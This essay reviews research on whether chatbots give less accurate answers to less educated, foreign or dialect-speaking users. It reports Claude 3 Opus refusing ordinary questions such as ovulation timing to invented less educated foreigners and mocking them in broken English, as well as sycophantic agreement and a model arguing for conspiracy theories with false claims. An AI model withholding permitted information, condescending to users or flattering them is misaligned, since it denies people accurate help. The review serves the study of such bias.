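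MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026) reports significant drops "across all three models and both datasets". This is true only in the sense that every model had a significant drop on each dataset in at least one experiment. The experiments agree with one another only for Claude 3 Opus.

### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control. It refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans, slightly less than in the control, and 3.77% from educated foreigners. The extra refusals, like the sharp drop in accuracy, therefore affected users who were both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions in every condition, and both refused most often when given no biography.

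Some of the withheld information was ordinary. When asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music and was a matter for a doctor. It also declined to tell Alexei which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, although it correctly answered that nuclear bombs do when it was given no biography. Other topics it refused to discuss with less educated Iranians or Russians included drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks. Claude answered the same questions for other users, so it can't have refused because it didn't know the answers.

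Refusals lower the accuracy score, so they probably account for part of the 25.5-point gap. Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't publish a refusal rate for that biography. If the rate matched the 10.9% average for less educated foreigners, the extra refusals would account for about 7 points, and wrong answers for most of the rest.

The researchers also marked which refusals were condescending, patronising or mocking. These made up 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but less than 1% of its refusals to educated users and less than 1% of the other two models' refusals. If that share also holds for less educated foreign users alone, Claude refused about 5 of every 100 of their questions in this tone. The true frequency may be higher, because some of the mocking replies that the study prints aren't really refusals. One of them correctly told Alexei, in imitation of his English, that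 "bar graph is right answer".

### Was Claude answering the villager or playing him?

Several of these replies sound more like Alexei himself than like someone talking down to him. Asked about beating inflation, Claude began with a stage direction saying that it was speaking in broken English, then said that people "in my village" don't worry about such complicated money matters. Another reply, to a question about the amniotic egg, was written in the voice of a country fellow whose expertise was in car repair and whittling.

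Claude may have treated the biography as a role to play. People often begin a prompt by describing a character they want the model to adopt, and a paragraph that opens with "Hello, my name is Alexei" could easily pass for such a description. The test's instructions didn't rule this out. If Claude was in character, its wrong answers and professions of ignorance were part of the role, and the accuracy score would measure how much science Claude attributes to a Russian villager. That would be evidence of a stereotype, which is worth knowing about, but not of poor service to someone Claude recognises as a user.

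But role-play can't explain all the refusals. In many of them, Claude plainly addresses the user as a separate person. It tells him that the terminology seems to lie outside "your life experiences in your small village" and that it wouldn't want to mislead him, which is the behaviour the study was designed to detect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't report how many replies were of each kind, so it's hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy reflects how Claude treats less educated people. They could have separated the two by stating in the prompt that the biography described the person asking.

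A later study, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), placed descriptions of invented users before factual questions. Among 2,000 cases it examined in which a description unrelated to the question had changed whether the answer was right, models adopted the user's identity in only 35. But the descriptions were neutral sentences, such as one about an aspiring shipbroker, and were probably less likely to prompt role-play than a paragraph in dialect.

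### The authors' explanation

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference training is partly responsible. They suggest that raters who know little about a topic are likely to give higher marks to answers that confirm what they already believe, whether or not it is true. A model trained on those marks may learn to give less accurate answers to less educated people. Perez and colleagues had proposed much the same.

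The study didn't test this hypothesis. It can be right only if raters with less expertise favour false answers more often than experts do, and the conversations they rate contain signs of their education. Without such signs, a model could learn to repeat popular errors but not to give them mainly to one group. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the same model before and after preference training, or by training one copy on experts' ratings and another on laypeople's. GPT-4 also went through preference training and showed no gap in the matched pairs, so the training doesn't always have this effect.

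The hypothesis also explains only part of what the researchers saw. It explains why a model might tell Jimmy a comfortable falsehood, but not why one would refuse to tell Alexei about ovulation, since a refusal doesn't confirm anyone's beliefs. To explain the refusals, Kabbara suggests in the MIT News article that training might reward models for withholding information from people they might otherwise misinform. The researchers also mention prejudice in the training text as a possible cause, because psychologists have found that native English speakers tend to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent and less educated. Any of these explanations could be true, and so could the role-play explanation, which doesn't require the raters to be prejudiced.

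### What else the biographies changed

Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in schooling, but also in dialect, region, occupation and hobbies. The extended version of the study acknowledges that language models caricature people when they imitate them and that this "may exaggerate results". Even without the dialect, the biographies would differ in how well they suit the questions, since a science question comes more naturally from a neuroscientist than from a man who whittles.

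Akpinar and colleagues found that this mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy by itself. They drew user descriptions at random from a large collection, so most were unrelated to the question. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model than Claude 3 Opus, fell from 40% to 18%. When the description suited the question, accuracy rose to 48%. In 206 of the 2,000 cases they examined, the model refused to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the person asking.

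This happened to educated users too. When an invented user who was an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, the model replied that its own knowledge was "focused on dentistry" and that it couldn't help with geography. If the user had been a fisherman, the same reply would have looked like contempt for the uneducated.

The matched pairs in the MIT study give both people the same hobbies, which removes part of this problem, but Llama's scores show another. Llama got 67% on SciQ with the educated American from the matched pairs, compared with 89% and 90% with the real biographies of educated Americans. Something in the matched biographies other than a lack of education lowered the score by more than 20 points. Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that they found no systematic differences between real and synthetic biographies, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

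### Would a chatbot know this about a real user?

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) object to the MIT design because real users rarely announce who they are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reply that the product may supply that information for them. ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details and carries them into later conversations, so a remark about leaving school at fourteen could be part of the context for a question months later.

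The information a chatbot stores about a user changes its answers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time with no information about the user, but only 35% of the time in people's own accounts.

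The MIT researchers cite this as confirming that models generally perform worse when they have personal information about the user. There is less evidence for that part. Participants asked only two questions from a standard knowledge exam, which Wang and colleagues had picked because the answers already varied. In a separate simulation, Gemini 2.0 Flash did score lower on 514 exam questions when it had an invented user's profile or chat history than in any run without either. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black and white men and women but didn't compare people by education, so nobody can tell from their data whether the drop is larger for less educated users.

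Models seem to be bad at ignoring irrelevant memories. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), when a stored preference was irrelevant to the request, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time, while the models did so 6% to 38% of the time. The more capable base models did worse. This supports the case that models answer worse when a user seems less educated, because a person's schooling is also irrelevant to how the water cycle works.

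*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether remembering a user's social standing changes how well a model answers. The researchers put a profile of an advantaged or a disadvantaged user in the system prompt, as a memory feature might, and gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding whose right answers don't depend on the user. Six models did significantly better with the advantaged profiles, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (80.1% against 77.4%), DeepSeek-R1 (81.6% against 76.6%) and Llama 4 Maverick (76.0% against 70.8%). One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better with the disadvantaged profiles, and eight showed no significant difference.

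These gaps are much smaller than the 25.5 points for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, and having any profile mattered more than its content. The profiles also mixed in money, family and connections, so they are weak evidence about the effect of education. In one pair, the advantaged user was a full professor at Stanford and the disadvantaged user was an adjunct at a regional university.

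If users never mention their schooling, a model would have to infer it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to evidence that models can, including *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). For that paper, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify a user's level of education in invented conversations with Llama 2 Chat 13B. The probe was right 96% of the time. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a classifier using only short strings of words and letters, with no language model, reaches 97% on the same conversations. What the invented users typed was enough to reveal their education, so the probe's accuracy can't establish that the model had inferred it.

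In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), a newer model, Kimi K2.6, did no better than chance at guessing people's education from their conversation history. It scored 33.0 on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms, while random guessing scored 33.3. It did much better at guessing marital status. So the memory argument is probably strongest for users who have told the chatbot about their schooling outright.

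### What later models do

Nobody appears to have tested a leading model from 2025 or 2026 with the MIT biographies. Doing so would take only about 36,000 short queries, with 1,817 questions run four times for each of the four biographies and a control.

The closest replication is another part of the study by Akpinar and colleagues. They tested three Claude models from 2024 on five sets of questions, with users described at three reading levels. The table shows how many points lower or higher each model scored for the lowest reading level than for the highest.

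| Model | SimpleQA (short facts) | PubMedQA (biomedicine) | GPQA (expert science) | TabFact (reading tables) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −2.12 | −9.76 | −3.42 | −0.40 | −1.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.45 | −1.51 | −0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.41 | −1.11 | −5.24 | −0.81 | −0.11 |

The average gap shrank from 3.3 points in Claude 3 Sonnet to 1.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it was close to zero in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But on GPQA, the hardest test for people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a statistically significant gap, the largest of the three models. The two Sonnet models often gave wrong answers to users who seemed less able, or steered them to simpler material.

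A low reading level is a poor stand-in for an adult with little schooling. Akpinar and colleagues' example is "a young student who likes learning about famous doctor", which sounds like a child. The pattern changed when they varied expertise instead. All three models answered more SimpleQA questions correctly for a high school student than for an expert, but two of the three did better for the expert on GPQA. These results don't look like a consistent penalty for having less education.

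Akpinar and colleagues reduced the effect of user descriptions by telling the models to act as an objective question-answering assistant and focus on the question. Without this instruction, an unrelated user description changed the SimpleQA accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% of its original value, and with it by 0.3%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the change was 89% without the instruction and still 58% with it. The reading-level results in the table all include the instruction, so they may understate the effect in a product without one. The MIT test had no such instruction, so its results for Claude 3 Opus may be close to the worst case.

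Unrelated descriptions also reduce accuracy less in models from 2025. On PubMedQA, Llama 4 Maverick lost 4 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 3, compared with 22 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Playing a role may also reduce accuracy less than it used to. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) told models to play school students of different social backgrounds and gave them SAT maths questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right in every role, and a Claude Sonnet model varied by only a few points. The questions were easy for these models, so harder ones might still reveal a difference. But a model that can play a struggling student and still get the maths right is less likely to fail Alexei the way Claude 3 Opus did.

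Specialised models don't always favour the educated. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) examines models' predictions of harmful drug reactions for invented people of different backgrounds. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical version of the small Llama model, was more accurate for people with lower education than for those with postgraduate degrees. An accuracy gap in either direction makes no medical sense if the drugs are the same, and the reversal suggests some small models react erratically to biographies, as Llama did in the MIT test.

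In newer models, the difference may lie in the complexity of explanations rather than their accuracy. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) describes an audit in which four models explained maths and science problems to invented Indian and American students. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families than to those from low-income ones, with differences of 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. The type of school mostly made no significant difference. A simpler explanation can still be correct, and a struggling student may prefer it. But family income is a weak indicator of how much maths a student can follow, and a gifted student from a poor family who keeps getting simpler explanations may never find out that more complex ones were available.

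## Whether models respond to who users are or to how they write

The biography test gives the model an explicit description of the user, but most people just type a question. A rival explanation of the service gap is that models respond to what people type, so a vague or error-filled request gets a weaker answer whoever sends it.

Suppose Ray, the invented school-leaver whose employer kept part of his last pay, writes "boss kept my money what do i do". A graduate with the same problem writes that she resigned on 3 March, her employer deducted $400 for a uniform, and her contract doesn't mention uniforms. She will probably get a better answer because a chatbot, like a lawyer, can apply the rules only to the facts it has. She would have got the same answer as Ray if she had sent his message.

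Even a complete request may get a worse answer if it is badly written. Language models learn from text in which careless questions probably tend to precede careless answers, and this pattern may persist after preference training. In the audit, the emotional tone of GPT-3's replies similarly followed that of participants' messages.

If models respond only to how users write, rewording a request should change the answer, and attributing the same words to someone else should not. Models could also respond to both the writing and the user. If Ray's wording is the problem, the chatbot should ask him when he left and what his contract says. If the model is reacting to his schooling, the developer has to train it not to.

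Opinions are hard to separate from wording. People who doubt climate change usually reveal it in what they ask, so a researcher who standardises the question may remove the opinion too. The main experiments have varied race, gender, class, quality of English and occasionally education, but not opinion, so their results are mostly relevant to the gap in how chatbots serve users with more and less education.

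### One request in better and worse English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) came close to varying only how requests were written. They took real Chinese requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had a language model translate each into English several times, at set levels of proficiency. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on five scales from a rubric for marking learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. A translation could combine a rich vocabulary with poor spelling, or the reverse, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

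All the requests were for writing tasks, such as drafting a message, editing a text or making up a story. The researchers sampled 5,000 of the 190,911 translations and gave them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model scored each reply out of five. It also had a good translation of the original request, so it could judge the reply against what the user had wanted.

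Better English generally got better replies. Writing one level higher on a single scale was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times larger. If every step on a scale brings the same gain, the difference between the lowest and highest levels is 0.12 to 0.42 points, and the upper figure equals the gain from a model a hundred times larger. People who write poorly in one respect often write poorly in others, so their losses would add up.

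These scores measure overall quality, not factual accuracy, and most writing tasks have no single right answer. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average of two human raters. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether poor English leads models to make more false statements.

The models mostly didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes, but they did mirror the content, organisation and vocabulary of the request. Someone who asks for a cover letter in thin, disorganised English will tend to get a correctly spelled letter that is also a little thin and disorganised, which is unfortunate if they asked for help because they find writing hard.

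The overall result is less surprising given that the lowest level of the content scale means vague or off-topic ideas, and a translation written to that standard may lose part of what the user wanted. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some had changed it. In a second analysis, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and spelling still went with better replies, but organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

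There is fairly good evidence that vague or misspelled requests get weaker replies, but not that ungrammatical ones do. It is uncertain how much of this applies to people with little schooling, because a model produced the poor English by imitating English learners, and an American who left school at sixteen makes different mistakes from someone translating from Chinese. The experiment also stopped at the first reply. A user might get an equally good letter by sending three more messages, extra work that Shelby and colleagues call increased labour.

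### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Dialect is hard to assign to either explanation, because it is both a way of writing and a clue to who the writer is. Haq and Saldías compared it with stated identity by having two small open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion or politics from their opening words. One began "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

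The six versions of the prompt differed only in the instruction before the fragment. In three, the user said he was a sales executive and a Black, White or Singaporean man. In two others, he stated no identity but wrote in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect associated with Black Americans, or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The sixth was a plain instruction in standard English. Across two models and six versions, the experiment produced about 26,600 responses. It tested race and nationality but did not test schooling.

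Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals on policy grounds. Haq and Saldías call the other 1,705 soft refusals, which include replies that asked for the full prompt. The table shows how they were distributed. The figure for the White and Singaporean users is the total minus the published counts.

| Instruction | Soft refusals by Gemma | Share of requests |
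|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 28% |
| User says he is White or Singaporean (two versions) | 848 | 19% |
| AAVE | 116 | 5% |
| Plain standard English | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 1% |

After adjusting for the difficulty of each fragment, the researchers found that the risk of refusal was 7.5 percentage points higher for the user who said he was Black than for the user who said he was White. But most of the rise from 4% to 28% also occurred for the other two men who described themselves. Perhaps putting a race and a job title before half a sentence made it look like the start of a longer request, so Gemma prompted the user for the rest.

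Haq and Saldías instead think that explicit mentions of identity set off safety filters and that dialect slips past them, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak". The counts don't support this well. Only 38 refusals were on policy grounds, fewer than one would expect if safety filters were responsible, and the White user received the most, 15. AAVE had far fewer refusals than a stated Black identity, but slightly more than plain English. Only Singlish had fewer than the plain instruction.

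The replies to dialect were also more negative. The researchers used a classifier to estimate how likely a reply was to show low regard for its subject, then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for AAVE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for the White user, on a scale where a single text can score at most 1. These differences are small, and a more negative reply is not necessarily worse. For example, when the sentence was about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity mostly got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while users who wrote in dialect learned that he had been convicted and gone to prison.

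The researchers also used only one instruction per dialect, and they, rather than native speakers, decided its wording. The AAVE version began with "Yo" and asked for "a quick lil' one-sentence response". A different sentence in the same dialect might have produced different results.

### The cue often matters more than the group

A much larger experiment supports the view that models respond to wording. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, and to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether an employer was breaking the law, or what starting salary to request. The right answers to these questions don't depend on race or gender.

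The researchers signalled a user's race in four ways: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with a real person of that race, or an explicit label. For each question, they measured how far the signal shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without the signal. They also checked whether two signals shifted the same questions in the same direction. The shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, compared with 0.66 between users of the same race signalled in different ways.

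Part of this pattern comes from the design, because two prompts that differ by one name are almost identical, while a prompt in dialect differs throughout from one with a name in front. But the pattern still undermines studies that use a single signal. For race, a single signal showed a different direction of bias from the majority of signals in 32% of cases. Two researchers could therefore report opposite biases in the same model if one tested only names and the other tested only dialect.

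OLMo2 provides the clearest evidence that models may respond to how users write rather than to who they are. When the researchers asked it to guess users' race, it never identified a user as Black from AAVE. Yet its answers to AAVE and standard English differed by 4% to 8%, depending on the task, the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It seems to have reacted to the form of the words without connecting them to a group.

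The data also contain evidence for the other explanation, that models respond to the identity they infer for the user. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, even when the question, the prompt's reading level and the race the researchers meant to signal were the same. Once the analysis included the model's guess, the intended race no longer made a significant difference.

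Reading level, estimated from the length of sentences and words, predicted answers in all nine combinations of model and task. More complex writing didn't always lead to better answers. Each additional school grade of complexity lowered GPT-5.2's salary suggestion by $254, and changed the chance of a "yes" on the medical and legal questions by half a percentage point or less. These effects are hard to interpret because reading level varied with the type of signal. Earlier conversations raised it and AAVE lowered it, so the effects may come from some other difference between the signals.

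Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar inconsistency in seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They signalled a user's age, gender or race in six ways across eight tasks, such as judging medical claims and deciding who was at fault in a personal dispute. This gave 24 comparisons for each signal, one for each combination of task and characteristic.

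When users stated their identity in the message, groups got significantly different results in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Real chat histories produced significant differences in 9, and names in the system prompt did so in only 1. Another signal reproduced exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of the 9 cases with real histories. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer, since people usually have a reason for mentioning their age or race.

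The biography test uses about the most explicit signal possible, so if schooling works like age, gender and race, the test probably overestimates the gap for people who never describe themselves. Still, a good many comparisons, 9 out of 24, showed differences in ordinary conversations that didn't mention the characteristic at all. The researchers didn't control what those conversations were about, so the models may have reacted to the topics.

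### Names and tone

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 30 prompts asking for career advice. Before each prompt, a one-line description identified the user as younger or older, male or female, and born in the US or an immigrant. Neither model refused a request from any of the eight groups, though a user who gets a full answer can still get a worse one. Gemma's many refusals may therefore have been due more to sentence fragments than to stated identity, since the requests for career advice were complete and uncontroversial.

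Tone differed somewhat between groups of users. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the US, about one extra word in every two or three replies. Llama replied less positively to older immigrant women than to younger immigrant men.

These results can't support strong conclusions, because Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of groups on four measures in two models, for a total of 224 comparisons. About 11 of these should look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The researchers didn't correct for this and describe their findings as exploratory. Hedging is also sometimes appropriate in career advice.

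Names are a subtler signal than a description, and in some countries they reveal social class. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) used Chilean first names and surnames to suggest a user's gender and class. Each message was in Spanish, began with "My name is" and asked for practical advice in one of nine areas of life. Class and education often go together, so this experiment is more relevant to people with less formal education than one about race.

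Across all nine areas, the effects were small and mostly not significant, but they were clearest in advice about employment. There, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, and a second model rated the advice they received as more helpful, by 0.26. Users with low-status names got more hedges and more emphatic words, a combination that Abeliuk and colleagues consider patronising.

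The direction of a name's effect on tone depended on the model. Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, was more positive towards users with low-status names, while the newer and larger Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference. This suggests that models haven't simply absorbed a general bias against poorer people, which should have pushed them in the same direction. The requests were identical except for the name, so the effect can't come from how well the user writes. Who the user seems to be therefore makes some difference, but for class that difference looks small and unpredictable.

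### What models assume, and what they remember

Models may make assumptions even about users who reveal nothing about themselves. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as how to improve a credit score, and asked them to infer who had written each one. The only sensible reply is that nobody can tell, and GPT-5 nearly always gave it. Many other models guessed, and their guesses about education were almost always "high". Qwen2.5-72B guessed the writer's education for more than 95% of the questions, although it rarely guessed gender or race.

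The models guessed because the researchers asked them to, which doesn't prove that they guess unprompted. If they do, their default assumption that a user is a graduate may help people with little schooling. A model would assume that a school-leaver who asks a clear question in standard English is a graduate, unless they mentioned their schooling or their writing revealed it. The assumption could also hurt them if the model gives a graduate-level explanation that they can't follow.

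A chatbot with memory is more likely to have information about who a user is. It could store an explicit statement of who they are, which had the strongest effects in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, or past conversations, which had weaker effects. Developers add memory in the hope of serving people better, and a school-leaver might well benefit from a chatbot that uses it to avoid jargon.

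In practice, users may not notice the benefit. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some used a version with summaries of their earlier conversations, some used one with a profile from a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with no information about them. People could tell that the first two were more personal, but they didn't find them more useful or competent than the third. Ratings of all three versions rose over the five days.

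At first, people were also less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels presumptuous when it seems to know you too soon. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with summaries had no earlier conversation to remember on the first day. It did have instructions to personalise its replies, and those may have changed how it gave advice.

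These results weaken the idea that personalisation alone will close the education gap, at least in the ratings people give. But they only cover how average users felt, on a subject with few right answers, so memory could still make a chatbot more accurate for some people and less accurate for others.

### Answering first and personalising afterwards

If stating an identity lowers the quality of a model's answers, one remedy is to withhold the identity until the model has generated an answer. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step method for doing this without retraining the model.

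1. A program searches the request for statements about the user or anyone else, such as their age, religion or level of education. A language model then decides, for each one, whether the answer would need different information without it.
2. A language model rewrites the request without the statements that make no difference, and the chatbot answers the rewritten version.
3. If the developer wants a personal touch, the chatbot adapts the style of that answer to the user. A check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

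In one example, a user mentions being in high school and then asks what sign marks the covenant for Jewish males. The method removes the mention of high school but keeps "Jewish" and "males", because the question makes no sense without them. In the third step, a high school student could still get the answer in simpler words than someone with a PhD would.

The researchers tried the first two steps on three open-weight models and 18 identities, including users with a high school, college or PhD education. They used four tests, covering common misconceptions, difficult general knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests that a model should refuse. To measure the spread between identities, they calculated

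PB = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|,

where sᵢ is the model's score with identity i, s̄ is its average across all identities, and n is the number of identities. If three kinds of user get scores of 78, 80 and 82, the average is 80 and PB is (2 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 points.

The method reduced this spread by 77% on average. It did not reduce accuracy, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 80.5% on the test of misconceptions with the method and 80.3% when the prompt mentioned no identity. People who checked 500 of the rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of them. In one of the errors, the method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

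There was little spread to remove, since PB was below 0.9 points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test before the method was applied. The method cut gpt-oss-20B's PB on general knowledge from 4.5 points to 0.3, and this single case contributes a lot to the average. In the other 11 combinations, the total spread still fell by about 70%.

Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was less reliable. It reduced the spread by 73% on general knowledge but by only about 10% on misconceptions and ambiguous questions, and it increased the spread on harmful requests by 32%. Akpinar and colleagues had more success telling models to focus on the question, though the results were also inconsistent, with much better results for one Claude model than for another.

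On misconceptions and ambiguous questions, education produced more variation than any other characteristic Zhang and colleagues tested. This gives some support to the idea that models respond to a user's stated schooling. But PB measures only how far apart the groups are, so a large value doesn't mean that the high school graduate fared worst.

Because the method looks only for explicit statements, it would help a user who writes "I left school at sixteen" before asking about tax, but not one whose spelling or vocabulary reveals the same thing. It might not have helped Alexei, the invented villager in the MIT study. Even if the method removed the mention of his lack of schooling, his fishing and his cars could remain in the prompt, and Claude mentioned both when it declined to tell him about ovulation.

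A developer could add a step that rewrites every request in standard English before the model answers it. This should help with spelling, but it can't supply the date Ray left his job. It could also change the meaning of a request written in an unfamiliar dialect, and the model would then answer a question the user hadn't asked.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To test whether models respond to who users are or to how they write, researchers would need real users of known education to put the same problems to current models. They would then have to compare the answers to the users' own wording with the answers to a standardised version. The problems should be ones whose answers an expert can check, such as whether an employer may make a particular deduction from someone's pay. The study should include enough people who left school early that researchers can analyse them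 as a separate group.

Everyone would read the same account of the problem and then ask the chatbot about it in their own words. The researchers would rewrite each request in standard English, without adding or removing facts, and send it to the model again. They would then resend the rewritten version with an added sentence about the user's schooling, sometimes true and sometimes false.

In a hypothetical test, graduates get correct answers 80% of the time and school-leavers 70%. If rewriting everyone's requests in standard English raises the school-leavers to 76% and leaves the graduates at 80%, then 6 of the 10 points came from how people wrote and the other 4 from which facts they included. If adding "I left school at sixteen" to a graduate's rewritten request then lowers its success rate from 80% to 78%, the 2-point drop comes from the stated identity alone.

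Such a study would need about 1,090 people in each group, each asking one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 75% at the usual significance level. If each person asked several questions, the study would need fewer people, but the number would fall less than proportionally because someone who leaves out important facts once will probably do so again. The GPT-3 audit had fewer than 300 people without a degree on each topic.

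Existing data can cover part of this. Abeliuk and colleagues point to PRISM, which pairs real conversations with information about the participants. But the conversations are largely about values, so there is often no correct answer to compare against. Participants also chose their own questions, so they may have got different answers just because they asked different things. A new study could also let participants continue after the first reply and count how many messages each group needs to reach a correct answer.

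## Whether an unwelcome answer is a worse service

People with minority opinions enjoyed their chats with GPT-3 less than other participants did. This may be because GPT-3 served them worse, or because it mostly told them true things they didn't want to hear.

The satisfaction argument:

1. If one group of users leaves less satisfied than the rest, the chatbot has served that group worse.
2. People in an opinion minority leave less satisfied.
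3. So the chatbot has served them worse.

The accuracy argument:

1. A chatbot owes its users accurate answers.
2. Accurate answers displease people who hold false beliefs.
3. So the displeasure of such people is not a failure of service.

If the premises of the satisfaction argument are true, its conclusion must be too. The audit gives some support to the second premise, so the dispute is mostly about the first. The first premise is appealing because it leaves the judgment to users, who know what they came for. But people can rate only what they notice, and someone who asks a chatbot a question usually can't tell whether the answer is true.

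The argument that an unwelcome answer is no worse a service if it is accurate is valid only if we also assume that the minority opinion is false, that the answer's accuracy caused the user's displeasure, and that the chatbot owes the user nothing besides accuracy. If a doctor correctly tells a patient that antibiotics won't cure flu, but then laughs at him for asking, the patient has good reason to complain.

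### Someone who denies that humans are warming the climate

Suppose a retired engineer believes that the sun explains recent warming and asks a chatbot whether he is right. He is wrong, because satellite measurements show no rise in the sun's output since the late 1970s, while the planet has kept warming. If the chatbot explains this and he gives it two stars, the satisfaction argument implies that it served him worse than it served a neighbour who accepts the science and gave it five. By that measure, the quickest way to serve him better would be to agree with him, but he would still be wrong and probably more confident.

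Such sycophancy is the opposite failure, because satisfaction rises while accuracy falls. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) deliberately created something close to this. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. When the model argued for the theory, 26.5% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against. Participants still preferred the model when it argued for the theory.

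| What participants reported | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Participants thought the model was about equally biased in both roles. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, the difference in false claims was larger (22.8% against 4.5%), and participants again rated the more misleading conversations higher on information, arguments and tone. If satisfaction measured service, the model would have served people better by misinforming them, so the satisfaction argument's first premise can't be right in general.

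The experiment only approximates sycophancy, because the researchers told GPT-4o which side to take. But participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so when it argued for one, it was partly taking their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found a similar pattern when models simply sided with the user. Sycophantic replies scored about 9% higher on quality and 6% to 9% higher on trust.

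Ordinary levels of sycophancy may do less harm than these results suggest. The model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still improved people's accuracy on average when there was a right answer. It also made their choices more alike, though less so when the model was made more sycophantic. So an engineer who consults a mildly flattering chatbot may still be better informed than one who consults nobody, but less well informed than he could have been.

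### How much an accurate answer displeases people

The table also counts against the accuracy argument, whose second premise is only partly true. Participants approved of the model less when it argued against their theories, but they still placed it on the collaborative side of the scale, gave its arguments 3.84 out of 5 and came away trusting AI slightly more than before. However, these participants were undecided, and firm believers may mind being contradicted more.

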